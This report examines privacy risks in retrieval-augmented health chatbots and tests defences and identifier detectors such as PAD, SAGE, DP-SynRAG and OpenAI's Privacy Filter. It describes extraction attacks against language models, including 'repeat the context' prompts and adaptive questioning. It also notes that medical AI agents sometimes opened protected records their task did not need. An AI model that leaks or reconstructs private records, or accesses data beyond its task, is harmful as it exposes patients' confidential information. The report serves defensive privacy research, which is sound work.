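Retrieval cut the number of leaked email addresses by about 98% or more, while the instruction had no effect on it. Retrieval probably works because a language model chooses each word based on all the text before it. A fragment of an Enron email on its own makes the rest of that email a very likely continuation. When two long passages about something else come before the fragment, other continuations become more likely, and the model draws more on the passages than on what it memorised.

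The W3C row supports this explanation but also shows a drawback of retrieval. With the W3C emails in the database, the model output 17 telephone numbers from its training data and 65 from the database. The total of 82 is about three times the 27 it output without retrieval. The medical dialogues that almost stopped the leak of Enron contact details are the same ones the researchers had easily extracted in the other test.

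The comparison with random characters was too weak to show what caused the reduction. The random string was only 50 characters long, much shorter than most retrieved passages, yet it cut the number of leaked email addresses from 245 to 62. It had almost no effect on reconstructed passages. Relevant documents might protect the training data, but so might any sufficiently long text.

### Retests on newer models

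Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, looked at what happens to individual memorised passages. They took about 50,000 passages of ordinary web text and gave the opening of each to Llama 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Falcon 7B. Then they calculated how likely each model was to produce the next 32 tokens exactly:

ℓ = log P(continuation | retrieved document, opening)

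They counted a passage as exposed if ℓ was above −16, which corresponds to an average probability of about 0.61 per token, or roughly one in nine million for the whole continuation. An attacker would need millions of attempts to have a good chance of getting a passage at that threshold, so this test is much more sensitive than reading one reply.

With openings of 32 tokens, Llama 3 had 116 exposed passages on its own and 95 with the most relevant document in front. The overlap between the two sets implies that 88 passages stayed exposed, 28 dropped out and 7 became exposed only with the document. With openings of 128 tokens, retrieval slightly increased the count, from 659 to 672, as 24 passages dropped out and 37 new ones appeared.

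Most passages that changed status were near the threshold, while strongly memorised ones stayed exposed whatever the document. Some new exposures had odd causes. For example, a retrieved document that included a forum question about a word for people who love silence made Llama 3 about 250,000 times more likely to continue Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn" correctly.

Satvaty and colleagues conclude that retrieval lowers overall exposure without eliminating it, but their counts show a clear reduction only for the shortest openings, and only in two of the three models. This contradicts the 2024 result less than it seems to, because Zeng and colleagues counted what the model actually wrote, while Satvaty and colleagues also counted what a persistent attacker might eventually get. The 2024 test is closer to the situation of a person asking one question about a tablet. Even so, a fall from 245 addresses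 to 2 does not prove that the other 243 had become unreachable.

Neither experiment relied on the markers that most chatbots put around the user's message and the reply. When Satvaty and colleagues added them, measured memorisation fell much more than it had with any retrieved document. Real chatbots may therefore leak less training data in this way than these tests suggest, with or without retrieval.

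### Whether the protection lasts through a conversation

People usually send more than one message. The man who asked about aripiprazole and gambling would probably ask next whether he can stop taking the tablets, and the chatbot would need his earlier message to answer sensibly. Most chatbots therefore include the conversation so far in each new prompt.

Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy*, tested how retrieval affects the leakage of training data. They used three open models, GPT-J 6B and two sizes of Pythia, all trained on a collection that includes Enron emails. The retrieval database held 200,000 Wikipedia passages. The researchers checked them and found none of the 168,202 email addresses and 23,878 telephone numbers they were looking for, so any that the models produced could not have come from retrieval.

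Each conversation had ten turns. It opened with the start of a real Enron message, and the later turns were designed to draw out contact details. The researchers ran the conversations with and without retrieval, and either kept the earlier turns in the prompt or cleared them each time. Each combination had 200 conversations, repeated with three random seeds. They did not count an address or number that was already in the prompt when the model produced it. This rule excluded between 29% and 53% of the raw matches in the main experiment.

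| Model | Earlier turns | Items disclosed per conversation without retrieval | With retrieval | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | Cleared | 0.51 | 0.13 | 74% |
| | Kept | 0.91 | 0.64 | 30% |
| Pythia 6.9B | Cleared | 1.68 | 0.29 | 83% |
| | Kept | 1.77 | 1.09 | 38% |
| Pythia 12B | Cleared | 1.87 | 0.33 | 82% |
| | Kept | 1.57 | 1.16 | 26% |

The protection lasts beyond one exchange, but it is much weaker when the chatbot keeps the conversation history. With retrieval on, keeping the earlier turns raised disclosure by a factor of 3.6 to 4.9. Shortening the history to one previous turn didn't help; disclosure was still about as high as with the full conversation, and somewhat higher in the larger Pythia model. The figures with history are the relevant ones for a health chatbot, since one that forgot each message would be nearly useless for follow-up questions.

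The likely explanation follows from the 2024 result. If retrieved passages protect the training data by competing with the text that triggers a memory, a history full of Enron-like messages and replies gives the trigger more weight. The experiment doesn't isolate this mechanism. A long history also made the two Pythia models' output less predictable, which may have contributed.

Khaderi and colleagues also ran the control that was missing in 2024, replacing the retrieved passages with random ones of the same length from the same database. When they cleared the history, the random passages produced between 91% and 99.5% of the reduction. When they kept it, the random passages produced between 47% and 78%, though that comparison was noisy. Much of the protection therefore seems to come from having more text in the prompt rather than from finding the right document. This weakens the idea that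 vetted medical sources keep a model from drawing on memorized data, since text unrelated to medicine might work nearly as well.

Some of the counted items may have been guesses, because most Enron addresses have the form first name, full stop, last name. With retrieval and a full history, the models could have built 42% to 54% of the counted addresses from names in the conversation or in the same reply. Removing these addresses left the effect of keeping the history largely unchanged, at 3.6 to 4.4 times. An outsider would also struggle to tell real details from invented ones, since only 21% to 40% of the new telephone numbers the models produced were in the Enron data.

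All three models are old, and none has the extra training that turns a language model into a chatbot, so the exact percentages probably don't carry over to current products. But Khaderi and colleagues seem right to recommend that nobody rely on retrieval as a privacy control, because the protection is a side effect that changes with an ordinary setting such as how much of the conversation to keep.

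### Public documents and patient records

Whether retrieval works as a safeguard depends mainly on what is in the database, and general descriptions of RAG often leave this unclear. The review *Generative AI in Medicine and Healthcare* gives clinical guidelines, electronic health records and medical literature as examples of a "trusted database". All three may be trusted to be accurate, but only the records are full of things patients told their doctors in confidence.

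*Cardiology knowledge assessment of retrieval-augmented open versus proprietary large language models* describes a database of 14 textbooks and 109 guidelines and consensus documents, which is as harmless as the thyroid chatbot's. The 2024 extraction method might obtain a few pages of a cardiology textbook from it, but that would be more of a problem for the publisher than for patients. A database of drug manufacturers' leaflets would pose similarly little risk to patients. Medical literature is slightly less clear-cut because it includes case reports about individual patients, although journals normally remove the names.

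The medical dialogues that Zeng and colleagues used, which are past conversations between patients and doctors, are an example of the other kind. A developer might well consider loading similar dialogues to make a chatbot's answers more natural, but any old consultation could then become a source for a new answer.

Newer models still disclose what is in records like these. *MedPriv-Bench* (Guan, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) added invented sensitive details to published case reports, then asked questions that a model could answer better by using them. Med42 8B, a medical model, had a leakage rate of 72.8% with no added protection. That figure is probably too high, because roughly a third of the leaks flagged by the program that judged the answers were not leaks according to human annotators. The program's recall of 90.7% and F1 of 75.3% imply a precision of about 64%. The test also counts a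 detail as leaked even when the reader is a nurse who needs it to plan the patient's discharge.

General assistants that retrieve from personal data show a similar weakness, at a lower rate. In *PrivacyBench* (2025), the search returned documents containing secrets 62.8% of the time on average, and the assistants disclosed a secret in 15.8% of the conversations designed to obtain one. When the questions were direct, the average ranged from 6.32% for GPT-5 Nano to 26.56% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These models withheld much of what the search returned, which is better than the 2024 models did in a different and harsher test, but disclosing a secret in about one conversation in six is far too often for a clinic.

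In BayLfD's *AI in a nutshell 1*, Bavaria's data protection commissioner attaches suitable conditions to the claim, under which the protection comes from separation. There is no need to fear that a retrieval system will reveal internal information to other users of the same language model if the operator configures it properly and either seals it off or strictly separates each customer's data.

When retrieval reduces the leakage of training data, it protects the people whose details were in that data, such as Enron's employees or the family doctors' patients. It doesn't protect the man asking about his tablets unless the operator later trains a model on his message. Using a database of leaflets keeps a stranger's notes out of his answer, but it doesn't protect his own message once the operator has stored it. One patient chatbot that answered from vetted material left its users' questions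 open to the public.

Leaflets are also medically limited because they contain nothing about the individual patient. They include the warning that aripiprazole sometimes causes compulsive gambling, but not which other medicines the man takes or whether he has had the problem before. A clinic that wants its chatbot to take those into account has to connect it to his record and then keep that record out of answers to anyone else.

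## Methods for keeping retrieved patient records out of answers

If the Harbor Street clinic does connect its chatbot to its patients' records, it can protect the records before they enter the retrieval database, during the search, or while the model writes its answer. *Privacy-Aware Decoding* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for the last of these stages. The method, PAD, adds random noise to the model's choice of words so that the model is less likely to copy what the search found. It leaves the records and the search unchanged.

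### How Privacy-Aware Decoding works

Before a language model writes each token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. If the prompt contains a patient's record and the user asks for a copy, the record's next token will often have the highest score. PAD changes the scores before the model chooses a token.

1. Clipping. If the list of scores, s, is longer than a fixed limit C (treating the list as an arrow and measuring its length), PAD shrinks it: s × min(1, C ÷ ‖s‖). Swapping one retrieved record for another can then move the list by at most 2C.
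2. Screening. PAD checks the probability of the top token, p, and the margin, m, which is the gap between the two highest clipped scores. If both exceed set thresholds, it treats the token as low risk and adds only a minimal amount of noise.
3. Risk score. For every other token, PAD calculates r = max(0.4, 1 ÷ (1 + log(1 + m))). A margin of 0.1 gives a risk of 0.91, and a margin of 2 gives 0.48.
4. Calibration. PAD then calculates k = 0.7 + 0.3H + 0.2 ÷ (1 + 0.1t) + 0.3(1 − p). H measures the model's overall uncertainty from 0 to 1, and t is the token's position in the answer, so uncertain and early tokens get more noise.
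5. Noise. PAD sets the spread of the noise at σ = σ₀ × k × r × 3, where σ₀ depends on a privacy setting and 3 is an adjustable amplification factor. It draws a random number with that spread for each score and adds it.

If two tokens score 8.0 and 7.9, a little noise easily reverses their order, and the answer continues differently.

The screening step is based on the assumption that private text tends to appear where the model has low confidence in the next word. Wang and colleagues take this assumption from earlier research, some of it on memorised training data. But a model copying a record from its prompt may have very high confidence in the next word, and PAD would then add the least noise. This could be one reason why much of the copying remains.

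### What the privacy accounting covers

PAD also keeps a running total of privacy loss, using a mathematical standard called differential privacy. A method meets the standard if adding or removing one record barely changes the probability of any set of outputs, S:

P(output in S, with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(output in S, without it) + δ

The same must hold with the two sides swapped. A small ε means an answer would have been almost as likely without the patient's record. At ε = 0.1 the probability can change by a factor of up to about 1.1, and at ε = 10 by up to about 22,000. The small number δ allows for rare exceptions.

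For an answer in which PAD added the larger noise to certain tokens, the total is

ε = Σ (2αC² ÷ σ²) + log(1/δ) ÷ (α − 1)

The sum runs over those tokens, and α is a parameter of the accounting method. Wang and colleagues set α to 10 and δ to 0.00001. With those values, each protected token would add 20 to ε if σ equaled C. Noise that large would already overwhelm the scores used to choose tokens, because no clipped score can exceed C. A readable answer therefore probably needs less noise, which would make ε too large to guarantee much privacy.

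Wang and colleagues acknowledge two further limits. PAD gives no formal guarantee for the low-risk tokens. The private records also influence how much noise PAD adds and where, so ε describes the noise in one particular answer and isn't a worst-case bound. Privacy losses also add up across answers, so someone who asks a thousand questions accumulates a thousand of them.

### Results on patient dialogues

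The main medical test used HealthCareMagic, the collection of patient dialogues from the 2024 extraction experiment. Wang and colleagues sent 250 prompts, each containing the name of a disease and an instruction to repeat the context. The system gave the model three dialogues with each prompt. The researchers compared PAD with three simpler protections.

| Protection | Pythia-6.9B: repeated text | Pythia-6.9B: perplexity | Llama2-7B: repeated text | Llama2-7B: perplexity |
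|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 264 | 10.94 | 235 | 10.74 |
| Summarising the dialogues first | 150 | 12.10 | 188 | 12.12 |
| Ignoring distant search matches | 140 | 11.45 | 178 | 11.01 |
| Uniform noise | 135 | 10.45 | 172 | 10.02 |
| PAD | 127 | 9.88 | 168 | 9.43 |

PAD cut repeated text by 52% with Pythia and 29% with Llama 2. Wang and colleagues define this measure as the number of prompts whose answers copied text word for word, but they report a count of 264 from only 250 prompts. They don't explain the discrepancy but may have counted copied passages instead, so the figures can't be converted into a share of prompts. Of the 750 dialogues retrieved, the number copied also fell, from 167 to 107 with Pythia and from 167 to 120 with Llama 2.

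Uniform noise did nearly as well as estimating risk, which lowered the count by only another 8 with Pythia and 4 with Llama 2. Differences that small could be due to chance.

Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict, and lower perplexity usually means more fluent text. It fell with PAD, but this doesn't show that the answers were medically better. Wang and colleagues suggest that replacing the hard-to-predict oddities in patients' messages with generic sentences lowers perplexity. One PAD answer said that alopecia areata, an autoimmune disease that causes hair loss, "is not a disease". In another test, the retrieved dialogue came from someone who had had four strokes and lost their family. PAD's answer repeated none of this but told the person asking about strokes that it was "sorry to hear about your experience".

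PAD was tested on patient dialogues, but its answers were measured by perplexity, which can't detect bad medical advice. Guan and colleagues are therefore partly right that PAD has not been evaluated in healthcare contexts. They also warn that noise could change the advice near a clinical threshold. If doctors recommend a biopsy at a 5% risk of cancer, a shift from 4.8% to 5.3% reverses the recommendation.

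More noise gives more protection up to a point. Raising the amplification factor from 1 to 10 cut Llama 2's count from 227 to 68. Perplexity was slightly lower at 10 than at 1. The strictest privacy settings stopped all the copying but made the output unusable.

Wang and colleagues tested only two small models from 2023, and results on current models seem to be lacking. PAD also needs access to the model's scores, so a clinic that rents a model from an outside company usually couldn't add it.

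*Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a newer small model, with a guard that blocks copied sequences of eight words. The guard eliminated copied passages of 20 tokens, but an attacker who adapted three questions to the model's replies still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts. Measures of copied text, including most of those used for PAD, would often miss a diagnosis that a model has paraphrased.

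### Removing identifiers before indexing

A clinic could instead delete names, addresses and record numbers before loading records into the database, so that neither the language model nor the company that runs it ever receives them.

Bodea, Meisenbacher and Matthes (2026), in *A Case Study on the Impact of Anonymization Along the RAG Pipeline*, compared removing identifiers from the source documents with removing them from the finished answer. They used 800 news articles, emails and court cases, and generated the answers with GPT-4o mini. Cleaning the documents first protected personal information better, while cleaning the answers preserved more of their content. None of the documents were medical records, and GPT-4o mini was also used to assess how much had leaked, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

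Deleting every possible identifier can make records harder to find. *Not All Entities are Created Equal* (2026) describes TRIP-RAG, which ranks names, places and other specific terms by how much each reveals and how useful it is for the search, then removes revealing terms that the search doesn't need. Compared with removing all such terms, this improved the share of relevant passages found by between 9% and 60%, with similar privacy. But Liu and colleagues report that selective anonymisation of this kind left a leakage rate of 0.17 on a set of patient dialogues.

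Removing every identifier may still leave a patient recognisable. One dialogue from the PAD test came from a 33-year-old man who had had psoriasis on his palms and soles for ten years and was rapidly losing his hair. It contains no name or record number, but a colleague might well recognise him. Ronaghi and colleagues note that jobs, places, family relationships and long medical histories can leave sensitive facts recoverable. They add that de-identification works less well for some demographic groups, so those patients would get less protection.

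This approach suits a database of past cases that the chatbot uses as examples. It is less suited to a patient's own record, because the system has to match the record to the patient. A clinic could store that match outside the text, but it would then need to control who can use it.

### Replacing records with synthetic ones

A developer can also rewrite the records and have the chatbot search only the rewritten versions. *Mitigating the Privacy Issues in Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) via Pure Synthetic Data* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method for this called SAGE. One language model extracts the important points from each dialogue, and another writes a new dialogue from them. A third model compares the new dialogue with the original and suggests changes, and a fourth makes them. The last two steps repeat until the third model accepts the result.

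With GPT-3.5 and the HealthCareMagic dialogues, 132 of 250 targeted prompts produced answers with at least ten tokens copied from the original data. Simple paraphrasing cut this to 81, the first stage of SAGE to 36, and the full SAGE method to zero. With Llama 3 8B, the full method reduced the count from 23 to zero.

Replacing the original dialogues with synthetic ones made the answers no worse, but the test could hardly have shown any damage. Zeng and colleagues scored each answer from 0 to 1 by its overlap with what the real doctor had written. The score was 0.077 without retrieval, 0.079 with the original dialogues and 0.094 with the synthetic ones. The original dialogues raised the score by only 0.002, so losing some of their content would probably have had little effect on it.

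The term "synthetic" also overstates the protection SAGE provides. SAGE builds each new dialogue from one real patient's important points, although Guan and colleagues write that the approach uses no actual patient information. Finding no copied text therefore doesn't show that the patient's story has been removed.

*Differentially Private Synthetic Text Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Mori, Kakizaki and colleagues, 2025) describes DP-SynRAG, a method that writes each synthetic text from many records at once. It first groups similar records. A language model then scores possible next tokens for a rephrasing of each record in a group. Software clips these scores and adds them up across the group before choosing a token. A diagnosis that many records share appears in the synthetic text, while one patient's name usually doesn't, because the scores from the other records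 outweigh it.

Mori and colleagues tested the method on invented patients with 100 made-up diseases, so that a model could name the right disease only by using the database. They counted how often a patient's full name appeared in answers to 1,000 ordinary questions and to 100 questions about who had a given disease.

| Model | Database | Correct disease named | Names leaked, ordinary questions | Names leaked, attacks |
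|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | Original | 87% | 4 | 85 |
| | Synthetic | 67% | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Original | 85% | 12 | 90 |
| | Synthetic | 67% | 0 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 86% | 22 | 81 |
| | Synthetic | 61% | 2.4 | 1 |

The figures for the synthetic database are averages over several runs. With the original database, Llama 3.1 revealed names 22 times when answering people who were only describing symptoms.

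DP-SynRAG incurs its privacy loss once, when it creates the database, so answering more questions adds no further loss. Mori and colleagues set its total ε to 10. An earlier method that adds noise to every answer used an ε of 10 per question, or about 10,000 over the whole test. Even a total ε of 10 is a loose guarantee, and the leak measurements are better evidence that the method works.

Using synthetic records lowers accuracy by about 18 to 25 percentage points, mostly for rare conditions. With Phi-4-mini, accuracy was 79% for diseases that appeared in more than 150 records and under 1% for those in 30 or fewer. Mori and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable, because a system that answered reliably about a rare disease would reveal that someone in the database had it. That seems right, but this limitation makes synthetic records a poor source for unusual side effects. Drug leaflets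 and published research can cover those without any patient's record.

### Restricting each search to permitted records

Suppose the man's wife, also a patient at Harbor Street, asks the clinic's chatbot whether aripiprazole can make people gamble. If the search covers every patient's notes, her husband's may be the closest match, and the answer might read, "One patient, a man of 41, began gambling within a month of starting it and has not told his wife."

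Suppose a clinic's chatbot uses a man's notes to answer a question from his wife, and the answer includes a sentence about him with no name, address or record number. The sentence looks much like a harmless textbook example, so an output filter would have to work out that it describes a real patient and that his wife could identify him. If the clinic's software limits the search to the wife's own notes and public leaflets, her husband's notes never enter the prompt, and the model can't repeat them however she words her question. The software has to base this limit on her login, because anyone can type a different name into a message.

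It matters whether a system checks permissions before or after it searches. Some systems search everything and then discard the records that the user isn't allowed to see. Liu and colleagues report that this exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of queries in one evaluation. They also report a test in which row-level security, a database feature that checks permission for each record, cut leaks between customers sharing a database from two in 1,000 queries to none. That difference could be chance, so the better argument for restricting the search is that it prevents unauthorised records from being retrieved at all.

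Access control still depends on accurate permissions. If a clerk files a note under the wrong patient, the search will return it to the wrong person. Some databases also follow links between records, for example from a patient to a relative. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system called Retrieval Pivot that checks permission at every link.

Keeping records out of answers is harder when the reader is allowed to see part of a record. A receptionist, for example, may need an appointment time but not the reason for the visit. *Contextual Candour* (2026) describes training models to reveal only what suits the reader's role. On a set of medical notes, the model that improved most still leaked restricted details 9.74% of the time. Filtering the answers of models without this training did not bring them level with the trained models. A clinic would do better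 to store the appointment time separately from the reason and restrict the search to the field the reader may see.

An AI agent may also have permission to open records that its task doesn't require. *Accessed, never disclosed* (2026) tested medical AI agents, which choose for themselves what to look up. They sometimes opened protected health information they didn't need, even though none of it appeared in the answer. The rate was 3.72% with DeepSeek V4 Pro. It fell to zero when a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, checked each request before it ran, though the check also blocked 0.57% of necessary requests. The checker used the same definition of necessity as the people who labelled the tasks, so it would probably do less well in a hospital where staff disagree about what they need.

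### Encrypting or isolating the store

Encryption protects records from someone who steals the database or runs its server. In *Privacy-Aware RAG*, Zhou, Feng and Yang (2025) propose encrypting each user's text and embeddings with a separate key. After a user logs in, the system decrypts only that person's records and searches them along with public documents. Separating users this way also serves as access control. They give mathematical proofs of security but no experimental results, so the effect on speed and answer quality is unknown. Encryption alone wouldn't stop the model from repeating a record once the system had decrypted it for the prompt.

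Liu and colleagues found that encrypting embeddings with a method that still allows similarity search reduced the BLEU score of an attacker's reconstructed text from 83 to 12. BLEU measures word overlap with the original text, up to 100. They warn that low scores can be misleading. In a test on clinical notes, the attack had almost no success even without protection, because its software processed medical language poorly.

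Some databases mark a deleted embedding as gone but keep it until someone rebuilds the index, and an attacker can reconstruct text from it in the meantime. A clinic that promises to erase a patient's notes therefore needs to check that its software also erases their embeddings.

A hospital can also isolate the whole system by running it on its own computers. Guan and colleagues describe a radiology assistant built this way, which used Llama 3.2 11B to answer questions about contrast agents, the substances that make organs show up on scans. It answered in 2.58 seconds on average, faster than the cloud models in the comparison. They report that data stayed entirely within the hospital, but also that the system used an OpenAI model to create its embeddings. If it used the same model to embed the questions, as similarity search normally requires, each question was sent to OpenAI.

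### What healthcare systems use

Guan and colleagues searched for published methods of protecting privacy in healthcare RAG and found only five studies.

| System | Main protection | How the study evaluated privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Radiology assistant | Runs the model inside the hospital | It didn't |
| Federated consultation system | Leaves records with each institution and sends the question to the most relevant one | It didn't |
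| DF-RAG | Shares encrypted model updates and depersonalised facts between hospitals | Experts gave scores from 1 to 5 |
| MediRAG | Checks the user's organisation, role and department before and after searching | Tested whether it kept restricted records from unauthorised users |
| On-device anonymiser | Removes identifiers on the user's device before sending a question | Measured how accurately it found them |

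Only three of the five evaluated privacy, and only MediRAG's study tested whether people could get records they shouldn't see. The scores for DF-RAG are opinions about a design. The review also covers 12 newer methods, including PAD and SAGE, most of them for RAG in general.

The wider field has a similar gap. Liu and colleagues examined 118 studies of RAG protection published up to July 2026, and only 21 mainly measured whether protected content leaked or could be reconstructed. Many of the others tested something else, such as whether an attacker could plant false documents.

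The on-device anonymiser is the only one of the five methods designed to keep identifiers in the user's own message from reaching the operator. Guan and colleagues report that it detected more than 95% of protected health information. If it detected exactly 95% and its misses were independent, about 23% of messages containing five identifiers would still leave the phone with at least one identifier visible.

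## OpenAI's Privacy Filter tested on medical text

An identifier detector can remove a name before the chatbot's operator receives it, if the detector is small enough to run on the user's own device and accurate enough to trust. OpenAI released a candidate, Privacy Filter, on April 22, 2026 (Bloomberg Tax, *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data*, 2026). OpenAI describes it as a small model with "frontier personal data detection capability", and it is free to download and adapt. It does very well on OpenAI's main benchmark, but its results on medical text range from mediocre to poor, depending on whether the text is an invented question to a doctor or a nurse's notes.

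### How Privacy Filter labels a message

In *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026) explain that they built the filter from a text-generating model, a smaller relative of OpenAI's gpt-oss models. Such a model reads only from left to right because it is designed to predict what comes next. This makes identifiers harder to find, since the useful clue often comes after them. In "the Harbor Street clinic", for example, the last word shows that Harbor Street isn't somebody's home address.

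The developers therefore changed the model so that it reads each token with up to 128 tokens on either side. They replaced the part that predicts the next word with one that assigns labels, then trained the model on text with the personal details marked. Privacy Filter has 1.5 billion parameters but uses only about 50 million of them for each token, so it can run on a laptop or in a web browser.

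The filter looks for eight kinds of detail: private people's names, addresses, email addresses, telephone numbers, web addresses and dates, plus account numbers and secrets such as passwords. Each kind has four labels, which mark a token as the beginning, middle or end of an identifier, or as a complete identifier. One more label marks ordinary text, making 33 in all.

The model gives every token a score for each of the 33 labels. Taking the best label for each token separately can produce nonsense, such as an address that begins and never ends. A decoding step avoids this by choosing the sequence of labels, y, with the highest total:

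total(y) = Σ s(t, yₜ) + Σ b(yₜ₋₁, yₜ)

Here s is the model's score for a label at token t, and b is an adjustable bonus or penalty for moving from one label to the next. The decoder rules out impossible moves and adds similar terms for the start and end of the text. The Viterbi algorithm finds the highest-scoring label sequence without trying them all.

Suppose the text is "12 Elm Road", with each word as one token and no bonuses. The highest-scoring label for each word is "begin address" for "12" (3.0), "ordinary" for "Elm" (2.0) and "end address" for "Road" (2.5), but the decoder doesn't allow that sequence. If "inside address" scores 1.6 for "Elm", labeling all three words as an address scores 7.1 (3.0 + 1.6 + 2.5). If "ordinary" scores 1.0 for "12" and 0.5 for "Road", labeling all three as ordinary scores only 3.5 (1.0 + 2.0 + 0.5), so the decoder marks the whole address. An operator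 can change the bonuses to make the decoder mark more text, which raises recall, or less, which raises precision.

None of the eight kinds of information the filter detects covers a diagnosis, a medicine or an age, so it would leave the drug and the gambling in the message from the man who asked about his tablets.

### Rules, name recognition and large models

Microsoft's Presidio, the older detector that did badly on chatbot conversations in the randomised trial, instead combines fixed patterns for things like telephone and card numbers with a separate model that recognises names of people and places. The patterns are fast and predictable, but they miss numbers written in unexpected ways. The name recogniser comes from general language software with little coverage of medicine.

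A third approach is to ask a large language model to list the identifiers in a text, then have ordinary software remove each listed string. Changing what counts as an identifier then takes only a new instruction, whereas Privacy Filter needs further training. But the best large models usually run on another company's computers, so that company would receive the patient's name before the software removed it.

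### OpenAI's own scores

The main test in the model card uses PII-Masking-300k, a collection of invented text in six languages. Measured token by token, Privacy Filter had a recall of 0.980, a precision of 0.940 and an F1 of 0.960. F1 rose to 0.974 after the developers corrected the collection's labels. They had another OpenAI model review the apparent false positives and excluded about 10,000 that it judged to be real personal details. Human reviewers checked 100 of those decisions and agreed with all of them. The developers tried the same review on details that Privacy Filter had missed, but agreement with humans was only 85%, so they left those labels unchanged. The corrections are probably right, but excluding false positives could only raise the score.

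A smaller test is more informative about chatbots. De Bourcy and colleagues put a clue such as "my home landline number" before or after the personal detail, or left the clue out.

| Position of the clue | Recall, all kinds | Recall, telephone numbers | Recall, addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the detail | 0.863 | 0.919 | 0.414 |
| After the detail | 0.705 | 0.574 | 0.368 |
| No clue | 0.584 | 0.318 | 0.214 |

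The model card also gives a recall of 0.956 for what appears to be the same set of English examples with the clue first, and doesn't explain why the two figures differ. The drop in recall without a clue matters more, because most people type only the digits when a chatbot asks "What number can we reach you on?" A filter that checks each message separately would then have no clue, and without one Privacy Filter missed about two-thirds of telephone numbers. Developers could reduce this problem by giving the filter the chatbot's question along with the reply.

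The developers also warn that Privacy Filter may miss uncommon names, initials and identifiers specific to one field, and that it is not "an anonymization, compliance, or safety guarantee". For medical use, they advise testing it on local text and making sure people can review its decisions.

On SPY, a collection of invented medical consultations and legal questions, the filter had a recall of 0.795 but a precision of only 0.414, for an F1 of 0.545. Further training on 10% of SPY's training examples raised F1 to 0.962. The test examples came from the same collection, so the trained model may partly have learned quirks of how SPY was made.

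### Uppala's test on medical questions

Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, independently compared detectors on 32 sets of text, including 2,000 examples from the medical half of SPY. None of the detectors below was trained on that half.

| Detector | F1 on invented medical questions |
|---|---|
| Presidio | 0.273 |
| Privacy Filter | 0.464 |
| GLiNER | 0.498 |
| GPT-4o | 0.702 |

GLiNER is a small open model that finds any kind of detail the user names. Privacy Filter had a recall of 0.818 and a precision of 0.324. GPT-4o had a recall of 0.949, and its recall and F1 together imply a precision of about 0.56. Privacy Filter clearly beat Presidio, but GPT-4o, a 2024 model, missed less than a third as many identifiers as Privacy Filter and raised fewer false alarms.

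The difference between medical and general text holds for every kind of identifier that Uppala could compare.

| Kind of identifier | F1, general invented text | F1, medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Account numbers | 0.958 | 0.672 |
| Email addresses | 0.969 | 0.504 |
| Telephone numbers | 0.933 | 0.485 |
| Addresses | 0.853 | 0.456 |
| Names | 0.777 | 0.406 |

Uppala concludes that Privacy Filter is best at identifiers with a regular form, such as email addresses, and worst at names and addresses, which vary with culture. The first column fits this well, but in the medical column email addresses score only slightly higher than home addresses. An email address looks the same in a medical question as anywhere else, so the fall in the email score from 0.969 to 0.504 probably has more to do with how SPY's makers labelled the text.

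The test's labels covered only details about the person asking the question. If a patient mentions a doctor's name or a sister's email address, removing it counts as a false alarm. Many of Privacy Filter's false alarms may therefore be details that a health chatbot ought to remove. But GPT-4o was scored against the same labels, so they don't easily explain why it did better.

Uppala also found that scores fell steeply in some other scripts. On a test of people's names, average F1 was 0.212 for seven languages in the Latin alphabet, 0.138 for Chinese, 0.038 for Persian and 0.027 for Ukrainian. This test is a weak guide to private messages because it uses encyclopaedic text, which tends to mention well-known people, and the developers trained Privacy Filter to mark private people. De Bourcy and colleagues got F1 scores of 0.878 for Arabic and 0.895 for Russian on invented personal details,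 although they made that test themselves. Scores for patients writing in these scripts are probably in between, and a clinic with many such patients would need to measure them.

### What the scores mean for 1,000 identifiers

Suppose 1,000 identifiers appear in messages like SPY's medical questions. With a recall of 0.818, Privacy Filter catches 818 and misses 182. With a precision of 0.324, it raises about 2,525 flags in total (818 ÷ 0.324), of which about 1,700 are false. If misses are independent, Privacy Filter catches every identifier in a message containing five about 37% of the time (0.818⁵), compared with 77% for GPT-4o (0.949⁵).

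The misses are probably not independent, because a message with odd spacing or an unusual surname repeated three times is likely to cause several at once. With the same recall, the share of five-identifier messages that are fully clean could be as low as 9%, if no message had more than one miss, or as high as 82%, if all the misses fell in the same messages. The real figure is likely to be above the 37% that independence implies, but each message that leaks would then expose more identifiers on average.

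Uppala's scoring could also exaggerate the errors, because it counted a flag as correct only if it started and ended at exactly the same characters as the label. If the label covers "Ruth Okafor" and the detector marks "Ms Ruth Okafor", the name is removed, but the result counts as one miss and one false alarm. This doesn't seem to explain many of the misses on SPY, because OpenAI found a similar recall of 0.795 on the medical and legal questions together when it scored token by token, which gives partial credit.

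The biggest uncertainty is that SPY's questions are invented rather than written by patients. Real patients make typing errors, abbreviate and leave sentences unfinished. A detector may therefore perform better or worse on invented text than it would in use, and Privacy Filter's results on hospital notes suggest that the difference could be large.

### Highly sensitive details and false alarms

In *REDACT*, Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) tested five detectors on 1,000 invented records in 25 languages and sorted the details in each record by sensitivity. The highest level includes medical information, allergies, religion, sexual orientation, ethnicity, criminal offences and dates of birth. Most of these aren't identifiers in the ordinary sense.

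| Detector | F1, all details | Recall, highly sensitive details |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 0.195 | 0.07 |
| GLiNER | 0.320 | 0.42 |
| Privacy Filter | 0.512 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.597 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.636 | 0.77 |

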